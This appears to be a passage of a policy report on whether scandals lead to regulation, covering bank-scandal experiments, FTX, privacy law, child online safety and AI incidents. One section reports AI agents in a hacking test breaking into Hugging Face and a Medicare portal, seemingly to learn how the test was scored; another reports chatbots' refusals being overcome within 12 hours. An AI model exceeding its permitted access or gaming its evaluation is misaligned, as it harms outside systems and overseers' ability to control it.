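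The researchers wrote five versions of the scandal article. One gave only the facts, two added comments from either a left-wing or a right-wing party, one blamed cozy relations between banks and the government, and one told a victim's story. All five modestly increased support for financial regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale (13 to 17 percent of a standard deviation).

The differences between the versions were not statistically significant. Lee told Grossmann that he had expected, as many campaigners would, that the victim's story would move people most, but it did about as well as the plain facts. Campaigners who have documents proving misconduct may therefore not need a sympathetic victim as well.

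When the researchers repeated the test later in 2020 with different banks, the overall effect fell to 0.06 points. The table shows where the articles had a statistically significant effect. The first column combines all five versions, and the second covers the version about banks' influence over the government, the only one they tested again.

| Country | First experiment | Repeat with a different bank |
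|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | No | No |

The researchers attribute the failure in the United States partly to the heated election campaign of September 2020. If they are right, corporate scandals are less likely to change minds during an election season, because people are busy with the contest between the parties. But this explanation deserves some suspicion because it came after a disappointing result, and chance could also account for differences of this size.

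They suggest that people in Switzerland trusted banks so much that there was no latent opinion for a scandal to activate. Yet the project's final report, CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, lists Switzerland, the United States and the United Kingdom among the countries with the most significant banking reforms after 2008. Governments can evidently pass major reforms even where scandals do not measurably change public opinion.

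The same report's analysis of press coverage gives the theory more support. Stories about financial regulation at first rose and fell with stories about the crisis and the bailouts, but from 2012 they closely tracked stories about scandals. This fits the idea that scandals keep regulation in the news, although hearings and new laws can also generate stories about scandals.

Participants in both experiments answered questions soon after reading. The published results do not establish that anyone still felt differently a month later, and passing a law usually takes much longer. Participants also read only one article, with no rebuttal. Coverage of a real scandal can last for weeks, which might strengthen the effect, but the company and its political allies can also respond.

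### Scandals that changed little

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2022 had most of the features that help a scandal build support for regulation. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used investments in FTX to fund trading by another of his companies. Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed that he was guilty of fraud. Cryptocurrency was also what political scientists call a *hard* issue, one that people have to reason through because they have no gut reaction to it. Voters' views on hard issues are usually less fixed, so a scandal should change them more easily.

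Even so, Americans never agreed on a remedy. Prospect reports that in a survey taken shortly after the collapse, 31 percent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14 percent of Republicans. The gap was wider between people who had learned of the scandal from media on their own side. Forty-two percent of Democrats who first heard of it from a left-leaning source blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 12 percent of Republicans who got their news from a right-wing one. Left-leaning outlets had described an unregulated "wild west", while right-leaning outlets had emphasized the moral failings of a man who was a major donor to the Democrats.

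Partisanship is only part of the problem, since even among Democrats, fewer than a third blamed weak regulation. People can want an executive in prison without concluding that the whole industry needs new rules. An AI scandal involving an executive who behaved unusually badly could likewise lead people to blame him rather than weak regulation.

Climate change is an example of an issue that has become *easy*, meaning that people already know which side they are on. In 2015, journalists revealed that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming decades earlier, while the oil company kept emphasizing uncertainty in public. When Culpepper and Lee later tested the story on survey participants, it increased support for climate regulation in Britain, France and Germany. In the United States, it increased support among Democrats but not Republicans, and it didn't make either group care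 more about the issue.

AI regulation still looks more like a hard issue than an easy one. Large majorities of both parties want more of it, but that agreement could break down. Culpepper and colleagues note that corporate scandals lose their cross-party appeal when they involve politically active executives, and several leaders of AI companies have become prominent political figures.

Prospect's reviewer asks whether the phenomenon is already a "historical artefact", noting that the book's most convincing cases are at least ten years old and that people have since become more partisan and get their news from more divided sources. Cambridge Analytica is a somewhat newer case, but the objection is still serious. The theory depends on people sharing one interpretation of a scandal, so it would be weaker if they no longer watch the same news.

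Karpf, a media scholar who admires the book, worries that billionaires who buy news outlets may be able to stop a scandal before it forms, because scandals reach the mass public through programs like CBS's *60 Minutes*. Larry Ellison bought CBS for his son, Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Culpepper acknowledges the problem, but Karpf finds the book's remedies half-hearted.

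To learn what makes reform possible, Culpepper and Lee study scandals that led to it. They don't claim that scandals usually lead to reform, and Lee told Grossmann that the average effect on regulation across all scandals "might not be that big". Their cases therefore show how scandals can lead to laws, but are little help in estimating how likely the next one is to do so.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems

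In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored. During testing, AI agents also entered other outside systems, including an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

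These were safety failures of the kind that people who fear the technology had warned about, because the agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Whether they were also scandals depends on the companies' conduct. An agent can escape a test without anyone lying or cheating, but the public can reasonably blame a company that runs a dangerous test without adequate precautions or continues after seeing signs of trouble.

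Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made that accusation. In September he sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until October 1 to answer (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the agents' behavior. He also cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

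Hawley's inquiry combined the two cases for regulation. He could blame the company for its decisions, and the warnings about extinction made a break-in at a technology firm sound nationally important. If either had been missing, the incident might have seemed like only a technical story or another data breach.

The concern crossed party lines. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026) describes separate demands for information and growing worry in Washington about AI programs eluding human control. In this respect the incident went better for reformers than the FTX scandal did, and it suggests that a corporate scandal can still unite American politicians. However, politicians' concern doesn't show that the public shares it, and senators risk very little by questioning a company.

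### What the incidents had led to by December 2026

Inquiries followed in Australia too. In the United States, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating AI companies across the industry. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, so the incident cannot have caused it.

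The White House's most prominent response was a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, much like those safety advocates ask for, but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI also paused some of its own training. Congress does not appear to have passed any binding safety law in response by early December.

That is not yet a clear failure for the theory. Dodd–Frank passed quickly after the Goldman Sachs hearing because the bill was already before the Senate and needed only a few senators to stop blocking it. Hawley sent his letter less than three months before the beginning of December, and a midterm election fell in between. If the theory is right, the lack of a bill close to passage may have mattered more than any lack of anger. The accord could also have reduced the pressure by letting politicians say they had done something.

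Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, was preparing hearings on AI safety. At her request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested four leading chatbots. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four refused at first but within 12 hours had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT and that its safeguards had improved since.

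Hassan called on Congress to pass AI safety legislation and planned hearings for the new Congress convening in January 2027. Like Levin in 2010, she used the powers of Congress to produce a revelation rather than wait for one. The emails Levin found exposed conduct that the public could recognize as dishonest, whereas the GAO exposed safeguards that did not work well enough. That may worry people without making them angry, and in the experiments it was anger that went with support for regulation.

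The available polls don't show how much the incidents changed public opinion. The incidents could account for the increase in support for AI regulation that Navigator Research found, but job fears and disputes over data centers also grew over the same period. They may also explain why hacking topped the list of AI dangers in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, but there is no earlier poll with the same question to show whether the fear was new.

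The polls show less evidence of the large rise in salience one would expect from the Cambridge Analytica experiment, since AI still ranked below inflation and the economy. Participants in an experiment read about one scandal with nothing competing for their attention, while voters in the fall of 2026 were also hearing about a war, rising prices and an election.

### Anger at Nvidia

The fiercest confrontation between Congress and an AI company that year was about chip smuggling, not agents escaping human control. On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about how the company's advanced AI chips were reaching China despite American export restrictions. AP's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling* reports that Republicans were strikingly willing to break with Trump in condemning the company. One Republican senator told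 Huang that he did not believe a single word Huang said.

Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but insisted that the company had followed export law and had not knowingly diverted any chips. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) adds that he and Nvidia's top lawyer had testified separately to two House committees that week, and that lawmakers said the lawyer had contradicted him. Huang told the senators that the company was working to strengthen its defenses against smuggling.

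This case fits Culpepper and Lee's account of a scandal much better than the Hugging Face break-in does. It has a named individual, suspicions of concealment, a rival power and a story that needs no technical explanation. It also suggests that such a story can easily distract from policy. The hearing was supposed to cover restrictions on AI technology, but senators kept returning to Huang's personal relationships, including one with an executive at a customer under investigation for smuggling.

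If the anger at Nvidia leads to a law, it would naturally be about export controls. Stricter controls might slow frontier model development in China, which some safety advocates would welcome. But the controls would not require any American company to test its models or to stop a test that was going wrong.

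## Privacy law after Snowden and Cambridge Analytica

Privacy law offers earlier evidence than AI law on whether scandals lead to legislation. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's access to data held by American technology companies. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. The European Union and California passed strong privacy laws in these years, while the US Congress held hearings but passed no general privacy law. People were angry at technology companies in Europe, in California and across the United States, so anger alone can't explain the difference.

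### The European law before Snowden

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on how companies and other organizations collect, use and store personal data. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in January 2012 to replace a directive from 1995. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, singles out three changes in the draft:

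- It would apply directly in every member country, whereas each country had written its own version of the 1995 rules.
- Companies would need people's explicit consent to collect their data, and would face limits on using it for other purposes.
- National data protection authorities would become more independent and could fine a company up to 2 percent of its global income.

The Commission drafted the GDPR without a scandal to prompt it. *Regulating the European data-driven economy* (Laurer and Seidl, 2020) traces the draft to institutions that had strengthened data protection advocates' position inside the Commission since the 1990s. A doctoral dissertation described in the University of Helsinki's *EU data protection policy heavily impacted by forceful lobbying* also found that the Commission's proposal resembled ones from civil society groups.

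The European Parliament also had to agree, and companies lobbied its members hard. Facebook's team in Brussels included a former British member of parliament and a German who had spent 15 years in the European Parliament. American officials helped the companies by warning that the law would damage trade and cost jobs. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2016) read more than 150 lobbying documents and found only three that clearly favored more data protection, two of which it had written itself. It judged that a third clearly favored less protection. The group had taken a side in the dispute, and it admitted that sorting such documents is inexact.

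The lobbying seemed to be working. In a 2018 summary of their research for Good Authority, the political scientists Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman write that members of the Parliament copied and pasted companies' positions into their amendments. By May 2013, the committee in charge had received more than 3,000 amendments and had postponed its vote. Jan Albrecht, the Green member steering the law through the Parliament, warned that they might end up only weakening the existing rules. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, had set out to strengthen the 1995 directive, but on June 6 she said she would accept nothing weaker than its level of protection.

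### How Snowden changed the politics

The next day, by Rossi's dating, newspapers published the first documents about PRISM, an NSA program. One described collecting data directly from the servers of companies including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple.

Rossi measured press attention to internet privacy by counting articles about it or the GDPR in leading newspapers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom from January 2012 to March 2014. He found that Snowden's revelations tripled this attention. Snowden and the journalists he worked with released documents gradually, which kept the story in the news longer than a single leak would have.

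*The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) explains why greater public attention hurt the companies that were lobbying in this case, which it does not always do. A multinational corporation (MNC) usually benefits from its money, expertise and political connections. Once the public is watching, opponents can use those advantages as evidence that foreign companies are writing Europe's laws, and European institutions start to worry about their own legitimacy. Public attention also turns a powerful foreign ally from a help into a burden for a business coalition. European companies that had lobbied alongside the Americans suffered because critics could portray them as tools of Silicon Valley.

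*Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation* (Newman, 2016) describes the evidence for this argument, which includes leaked position papers from business groups and an analysis of five key parts of the law. For example, many companies wanted to drop the duty to tell customers about data breaches, but the final text kept a strong version of it, following the advice of the advocacy group European Digital Rights.

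Politicians changed sides quickly. Germany had been among the strongest opponents of the GDPR in the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate legislation, but Chancellor Angela Merkel now wanted stronger privacy rules and criticized Britain for delay. Conservative members of the Parliament asked for a clause against NSA surveillance. The committee approved its version in the fall of 2013 with one vote against, and the full Parliament backed it in March 2014 with 621 votes in favor. The EU adopted the law in 2016, and it took effect on May 25, 2018.

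The head of DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, complained that Reding was confusing matters by linking PRISM to her bill, since the biggest threat to privacy was government surveillance. He was defending his members' interests, but he was right that the issues differed, because the scandal was about spying and the bill was mostly about what companies could do with data. Reding could still call the reform "Europe's answer" to PRISM because it was already before the Parliament. Anger about one problem can help pass a law about a related one if the law has already been drafted.

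### How much credit Snowden deserves

Rossi's account covers a single law and stops in March 2014, two years before that law was adopted. The lead committee had not voted when the leaks began, so nobody knows how many of the 3,000 amendments it would have accepted. The companies had still made real progress, since other committees' opinions on the law already reflected what the companies wanted.

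Some researchers emphasize other causes. A thesis by Janciute argues that institutional factors, including the Parliament's own commitment to citizens' rights, were decisive, and treats Snowden's disclosures as an outside event that the institutions reacted to. *Choosing lobbying sides* (2018) used a new lobbying dataset and found that business was divided. Companies in finance and retail faced particular costs and had reason to oppose the GDPR, but a large and varied group of companies with more lobbying power supported it. If that is right, the law was less of a defeat for business than Rossi suggests.

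Laurer and Seidl combine the two explanations. In their view, institutions produced a strong draft before 2012, and the Snowden revelations then kept it from being weakened by encouraging policymakers to distance themselves from business. This account fits the dates best, because the strict proposal came well before the leaks and politicians changed their positions after them.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal cannot have caused the GDPR. The whistleblower's account appeared in the Guardian and the New York Times on March 17, 2018, according to a release from campaign groups published by Common Dreams (2018). By then the GDPR had been law for almost two years, and it took effect about two months later. The law is easy to mistake for a response to the scandal because the public noticed both that spring.

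### California's ballot threat

California's law passed after Cambridge Analytica, but work on it began in January 2016, when Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer with no background in technology, started researching privacy. He concluded that large companies were too powerful for the legislature to fix the problem by itself, so he chose a ballot initiative, which lets Californians vote directly on a proposed law if enough of them sign a petition.

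Alastair Mactaggart told a Senate committee that he submitted the first version of his privacy initiative in September 2017 and a revised one in October (*Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*, 2019). From January to May 2018 he collected 629,000 signatures; 366,000 were required. The Cambridge Analytica story broke in the middle of this campaign. In CalMatters' *What I’ll tell Congress about CA’s new privacy law*, he credited the public outcry with giving him an "unprecedented opportunity". The scandal probably made his initiative more likely to pass, but he had already finished the text.

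California law let him withdraw the initiative until June 28, 2018, if he reached a compromise with the legislature. He agreed to do so if lawmakers passed an acceptable bill and the governor signed it by that date. Legislators could not vote on a bill until its text had been public for 72 hours, which left them even less time. Both houses passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously on June 28, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it within two hours of the final vote. This was less than a week after the text became public, according to *Closer Look at Privacy Law* (2018) in CalChamber Alert, a publication of the state's chamber of commerce. The chamber said lawmakers had rushed the bill through to avoid an "even worse" initiative.

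A legislature can usually block a reform by doing nothing, but Mactaggart took that option away. If lawmakers rejected his bill, voters would likely decide on an initiative that lawmakers had not written and would struggle to change. Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline* explains that amending the initiative after it passed would have required 70 percent of the votes in both houses, compared with a simple majority for an ordinary law.

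Companies faced a similar choice. Facebook, Google and Verizon had each given $200,000 to the campaign against the initiative, and a full campaign would have cost far more. Let *p* be the chance that the initiative passes, *I* what it would cost a company, *C* the cost of campaigning against it and *B* the cost of the compromise bill. The company does better with the compromise if:

B < C + pI

Suppose, hypothetically, that the initiative would cost a company $100 million, the campaign against it $10 million, and the bill $60 million. If the initiative has a 20 percent chance of passing, fighting it makes sense because the expected cost is $30 million. At 80 percent, the expected cost is $90 million, so the bill is much cheaper. The two options cost the same at 50 percent.

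Fox and Hounds Daily's *The Legislature Nose-to-Nose with Ballot Initiatives* (2018) makes the general point that an initiative gives its sponsor serious leverage only if it has a very credible chance of passing. Mactaggart had far more signatures than he needed, and a scandal about the misuse of personal data had been in the news for weeks that spring. Public anger could therefore influence legislators and companies before any vote, because they had to consider what angry voters might do in November.

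### What Mactaggart gave up

Mactaggart accepted a compromise law rather than risk losing the election. The compromise added some consumer rights that the initiative had lacked, but it weakened the right to sue. Individuals could sue only over certain data breaches and had to rely on the state attorney general to enforce the rest of the law.

Not all privacy advocates were pleased with the law. *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California, whom Mactaggart had publicly thanked for her help. Ozer said the law was hastily drafted and "utterly fails" to provide the protections the public had demanded after Cambridge Analytica.

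By accepting an ordinary law, Mactaggart accepted the risk that a simple majority of legislators could later weaken it. Technology companies pushed for this within weeks, but by his account his coalition persuaded legislators to leave the main provisions alone. In 2020 he returned with a second initiative, which voters approved, that strengthened the law. The threat of an initiative had been enough to get the law passed, but he evidently thought it would take a vote to make it stronger and harder to undo.

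The same method is open to anyone who can pay for signatures. The Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018) reports that in the same week, the soda industry won a 12-year ban on new local soda taxes by using an initiative on which it had spent more than $7 million. One legislator compared the week's bargaining to extortion. Mactaggart acknowledged that the process gives wealthy people enormous leverage, but argued that it is necessary when an industry has a grip on the legislature. Distrust of companies made his threat believable, but he still needed money to get his proposal onto the ballot.

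### Why Congress passed no general law

Congress showed interest in the issue. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on Cambridge Analytica in June 2018, and the full Commerce Committee held one on the European and Californian privacy laws that October. According to MeriTalk, the committee's Republican chairman, John Thune, had said that industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that consumers needed a national standard.

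Large technology companies told Congress that they also favored federal privacy rules. The Intercept's *Big Tech Is Appealing to Congress to Help Get Around California’s New Online Privacy Law* (2018) reports Mactaggart's fear that the companies wanted Congress to override his California law. Almost everyone in the debate could therefore support a federal privacy law while wanting opposite things from it.

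The main dispute is over *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The dispute was still unresolved in June 2026, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill. By then, 22 states had privacy laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that the bill would let people delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, but would also preempt all state laws related to its provisions.

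Republicans argued that a single standard would spare businesses a confusing patchwork of state laws and protect people in states with no privacy law. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, replied that Maryland could no longer stop companies from selling its residents' sensitive data, and that Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. Both sides can be right, because a moderate national law helps people in states without a privacy law but hurts people in states with a stricter one. Each strong state law increases the number of people who would lose protections under a weak federal one, which makes agreement in Congress harder.

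A second dispute is about who may enforce the law. Advocates want a *private right of action*, which lets individuals sue companies that break it, partly because a government agency may be too busy or too friendly to the industry to act. Businesses fear this would lead to too many lawsuits. The SECURE Data Act would leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. At the hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, criticized the bill for this and called its limits on data collection a step back from earlier bipartisan bills, none of which had become law.

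Committees make both disputes harder to settle. The majority party chooses each committee's chair, who largely decides which bills get hearings and votes. John Joyce, the Pennsylvania Republican who sponsored the bill, led a Republican working group whose stated goals included a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans". That is a sensible way to get a bill through a Republican-controlled committee, but it gives Democrats little reason to support the bill later, when it would probably need some of their votes in the Senate. Even some Republicans had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's permission before sharing their data, while the bill would make people opt out unless the data was sensitive.

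Narrower bills have made more progress. Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 for a bill on health data from sources such as apps and wearable devices. Bill Cassidy, who introduced the bill and negotiated the changes to it, also controlled the committee's agenda as its chair. Bills to protect children online have also advanced.

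Congress does not appear to have passed a general privacy law by early December 2026. The SECURE Data Act will expire with the current Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control the House and the committee that handles privacy, while the similar dispute over state AI laws continues. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a possible compromise from the AI debate called *floor preemption*, in which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. This would satisfy Pallone's objection, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which they most want to avoid.

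### What Europe and California had that Congress lacked

| | Draft | Scandal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | January 2012 | Snowden, June 2013 | Law adopted in 2016 |
| California | September 2017 | Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | Law passed in June 2018, strengthened in 2020 |
| US Congress | No draft that both parties accepted | Both scandals | Hearings, but no general law by December 2026 |

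In both Europe and California, somebody had written a detailed proposal before the scandal. This supports Culpepper and Lee's view that anger can open a policy window but cannot supply the policy. Culpepper and colleagues cite California's law as a sign that governments have started to take on the technology companies since Cambridge Analytica. That claim should be qualified, because although the scandal helped, Mactaggart was already collecting signatures when it broke.

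Congress has had plenty of draft privacy laws, but reformers also needed a way around the people who could block them. Mactaggart had the ballot initiative, which has no national equivalent in the United States. In Europe, the Commission had put a strict proposal on the agenda, and a supporter of it led the negotiations in the Parliament. Opponents could weaken or delay it, but they couldn't easily keep it from coming to a vote the way a committee chair in Congress can.

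The GDPR also created a single set of rules across many governments, as preemption would in the United States. This was easier in Europe partly because its countries already shared the 1995 rules, which Reding could treat as a minimum while arguing about how far to go beyond them. Congress has no general privacy law to start from, so a national standard could easily end up weaker than what the strictest states already require.

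Reformers also need a demand simple enough for people to support without studying the details. Mactaggart summarized his as "tell me what you know about me. Stop selling it. Keep it safe." He thought companies might not have enough money to defeat a question like that. The GDPR was far too complicated to reduce to a slogan, but after Snowden a vote for it became a vote to protect Europeans from American surveillance. In Congress, nobody has found a similarly simple way to ask whether federal law should override state law.

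Three cases are too few to establish which of these advantages mattered most. European politicians could also blame foreign companies and a foreign government, while members of Congress would have had to act against some of their own country's most successful companies. California acted anyway, although many of those companies are based there.

### What the laws changed for users and companies

On paper, both laws changed a lot. The GDPR gave Europeans rights over their data that apply even when a company handles it in another country. In 2018, Facebook and Microsoft said they would extend some version of these rights to Americans. California's law gave residents the right to see their data, have it deleted and stop its sale. It also banned the sale of data about children under 16 without permission. The California law covered only businesses with at least $25 million in annual revenue or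 a large trade in personal data, whereas the GDPR covers organizations of any size.

Mactaggart, a sharp early critic of the GDPR, told the Senate in March 2019 that most people just click "I agree" when a familiar company asks for consent. He also said that Google required publishers to collect consent on its behalf, so newspaper readers in Europe had to accept Google's tracking to read the paper. By his account, the law had not changed how the biggest platforms track people across the web. He worried that it might even help those platforms, since people are less likely to trust an unknown start-up with their data.

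These claims deserve some caution because Mactaggart was promoting a rival design and the GDPR had been in effect for less than ten months. By his own figures, Google and Facebook already took 63 percent of American digital advertising revenue in 2017, so their dominance afterward does not by itself show that the GDPR caused it. That would require evidence that their share grew faster than it would have without the law.

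Mactaggart's alternative also has weaknesses. California's law lets companies keep collecting data and mainly restricts its sale, and it protects only people who opt out. He expected browsers to make opting out easy with a setting that people would need to turn on only once. That would avoid repeated pop-ups, but people would still have to know the setting exists.

Results also depend on enforcement. Ireland, which hosts the European headquarters of Apple and Facebook, had a lax attitude to privacy before the GDPR, according to Good Authority. The GDPR gave all EU countries the same rules but left national authorities to impose the fines, so some could still be less strict than others. In California, companies had 30 days to fix a violation before they faced a penalty of up to $7,500. If each person's record counts as a separate violation, a large company could owe an enormous sum, but only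 if the attorney general brings a case.

Lawmakers can also weaken a law after public anger has passed. The European Commission, which wrote the strict 2012 draft of the GDPR, has since proposed loosening parts of the law. A scandal may give reformers enough support to pass a law, but they need more lasting support to defend it.

Both laws rely heavily on individuals making choices about their own data. At the June 2026 hearing, Cliff Bentz, a Republican congressman from Oregon, said he often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and automatically clicks "yes". Relying on individual choice would be even less useful against a dangerous AI system, which could harm people who had never used it or agreed to anything.

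## Child safety, social media and chatbots

Harm to children has become probably the most productive grievance Americans have against technology companies, partly because a nine-year-old can't sensibly decide what a company may do with personal data. It has led to jury verdicts, many state laws and a settlement of up to $17 billion, although Congress has not passed the law that campaigners most want. Since 2024, many of the same politicians and lawyers have also targeted companies that make AI chatbots.

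### Why harm to children moves politicians

Tammy Rodriguez of Connecticut began campaigning for online safety after her 11-year-old daughter, Selena, died in 2021. According to Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026), she used to stay quietly in the background, but in 2024 she told Selena's story into a microphone in an Apple store in New York. She belongs to a coalition of bereaved parents from across the political spectrum.

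In Culpepper, Jung and Lee's experiments with bank scandals, a victim's story moved readers no more than the plain facts did. Identifiable victims may therefore matter less because their stories persuade the public than because their families campaign afterward. A bereaved parent may campaign for years and has no commercial interest that lobbyists can point to. Politicians also find parents harder to ignore than polls. According to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban*, Senator Hawley pressed Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, at a 2024 Senate hearing to apologize to families in the room, and he did.

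Culpepper and Lee think a scandal needs wrongdoing, and leaked documents supply evidence of it. In *After Meta's Historic Settlement, Congress Must Protect Children Online*, Blackburn (2026) writes that internal Meta documents estimated that 100,000 children a day received sexually explicit messages from adults, and that executives refused to change the algorithms responsible. Marsha Blackburn is a Republican senator promoting her own bill, and Meta denies the states' allegations against it. But a company looks much worse if it studied a harm and kept the results to itself than if it failed to foresee the harm.

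The issue also suits both parties. Conservatives can support restrictions as a defense of parents' authority and progressives can support them as consumer protection, without either side having to accept the other's general view of technology companies.

### Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, regulators and Congress in 2021. Some described the company's research on Instagram and teenage girls' body image. She testified before a Senate subcommittee that October, and four months later Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

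The bill's central provision is a *duty of care*, which would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent certain harms to minors, such as sexual exploitation, eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024. A House committee approved an amended version, but House leaders never held a floor vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

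The House passed its own version on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117, as part of a package of 14 measures called the KIDS Act. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, explains that the House version replaces the duty of care with a requirement to maintain and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a list of harms. The list omits several mental health problems named in the Senate bill. A company could probably comply with the House bill by following a sensible written policy, even if its product kept making children ill, whereas a duty of care could lead a court to examine the product's design.

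Supporters of the duty of care preferred no bill to a weak one. Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to Straight Arrow News' *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*. A Senate committee then unanimously approved the stronger bill on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). On September 30, Blumenthal tried to pass it through a procedure that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

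Paul's reason was that platforms afraid of liability would remove speech the Constitution protects. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* adds that the ACLU opposes both bills on free-speech grounds, and that Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who voted for KOSA in committee, still worries that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people. The free-speech objection is serious because a platform that might be held liable for a teenager's eating disorder could delete recovery forums along with the material that encourages the illness.

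In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version. Lawmakers returned on November 30 with three working weeks left and needed much of that time to fund the government, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). In December, National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026) found that Congress had enacted no law on minors online that year. KOSA, like the SECURE Data Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

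KOSA has had almost every advantage that distrust of companies can give a bill: leaked documents, sympathetic victims, sponsors from both parties and a draft that was ready early. After almost five years, it has still not become law. Campaigners for AI safety rules should not expect public anger to get a bill through Congress quickly, although a rule on testing models for dangerous abilities would raise fewer free speech questions.

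### Britain's Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom did adopt duties of this kind in the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023. The British government had proposed them in 2019, two years before Haugen's disclosures and after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell in 2017. Her father became a prominent campaigner, and in 2022 a coroner concluded that material she saw online had contributed to her death.

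Companies covered by the act must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal material, and those whose services children are likely to use must also assess risks to children. They must then take proportionate steps to reduce those risks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information, appoint an outside expert to examine a company, and fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and the duties on protecting children took effect that July.

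The British act is closer to AI safety legislation than KOSA is, because it combines risk assessment, outside examination and large fines. Opponents also have fewer chances to block a bill when a British government has a parliamentary majority. But the act has not satisfied people who want children off social media. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* notes that the United Kingdom has since announced plans for restrictions on users under 16, and that France's top court blocked a ban for children under 15.

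### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia moved faster than either country. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* traces the ban to Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife urged him to act. He announced a plan for his state in 2024. The national government followed with support from both major parties, and Parliament passed a law that November.

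Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, while children and parents face no penalty. Within days, the platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026).

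The online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. Its first results compare children before the ban with children three months into it.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media at all, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
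| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The ban apparently persuaded or forced about a fifth of account holders to give up their accounts, but many of them seem to have kept watching without one. About half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had never asked them to verify their age. A separate University of Newcastle, Australia, study of 408 people aged 12 to 17 found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months. It found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect.

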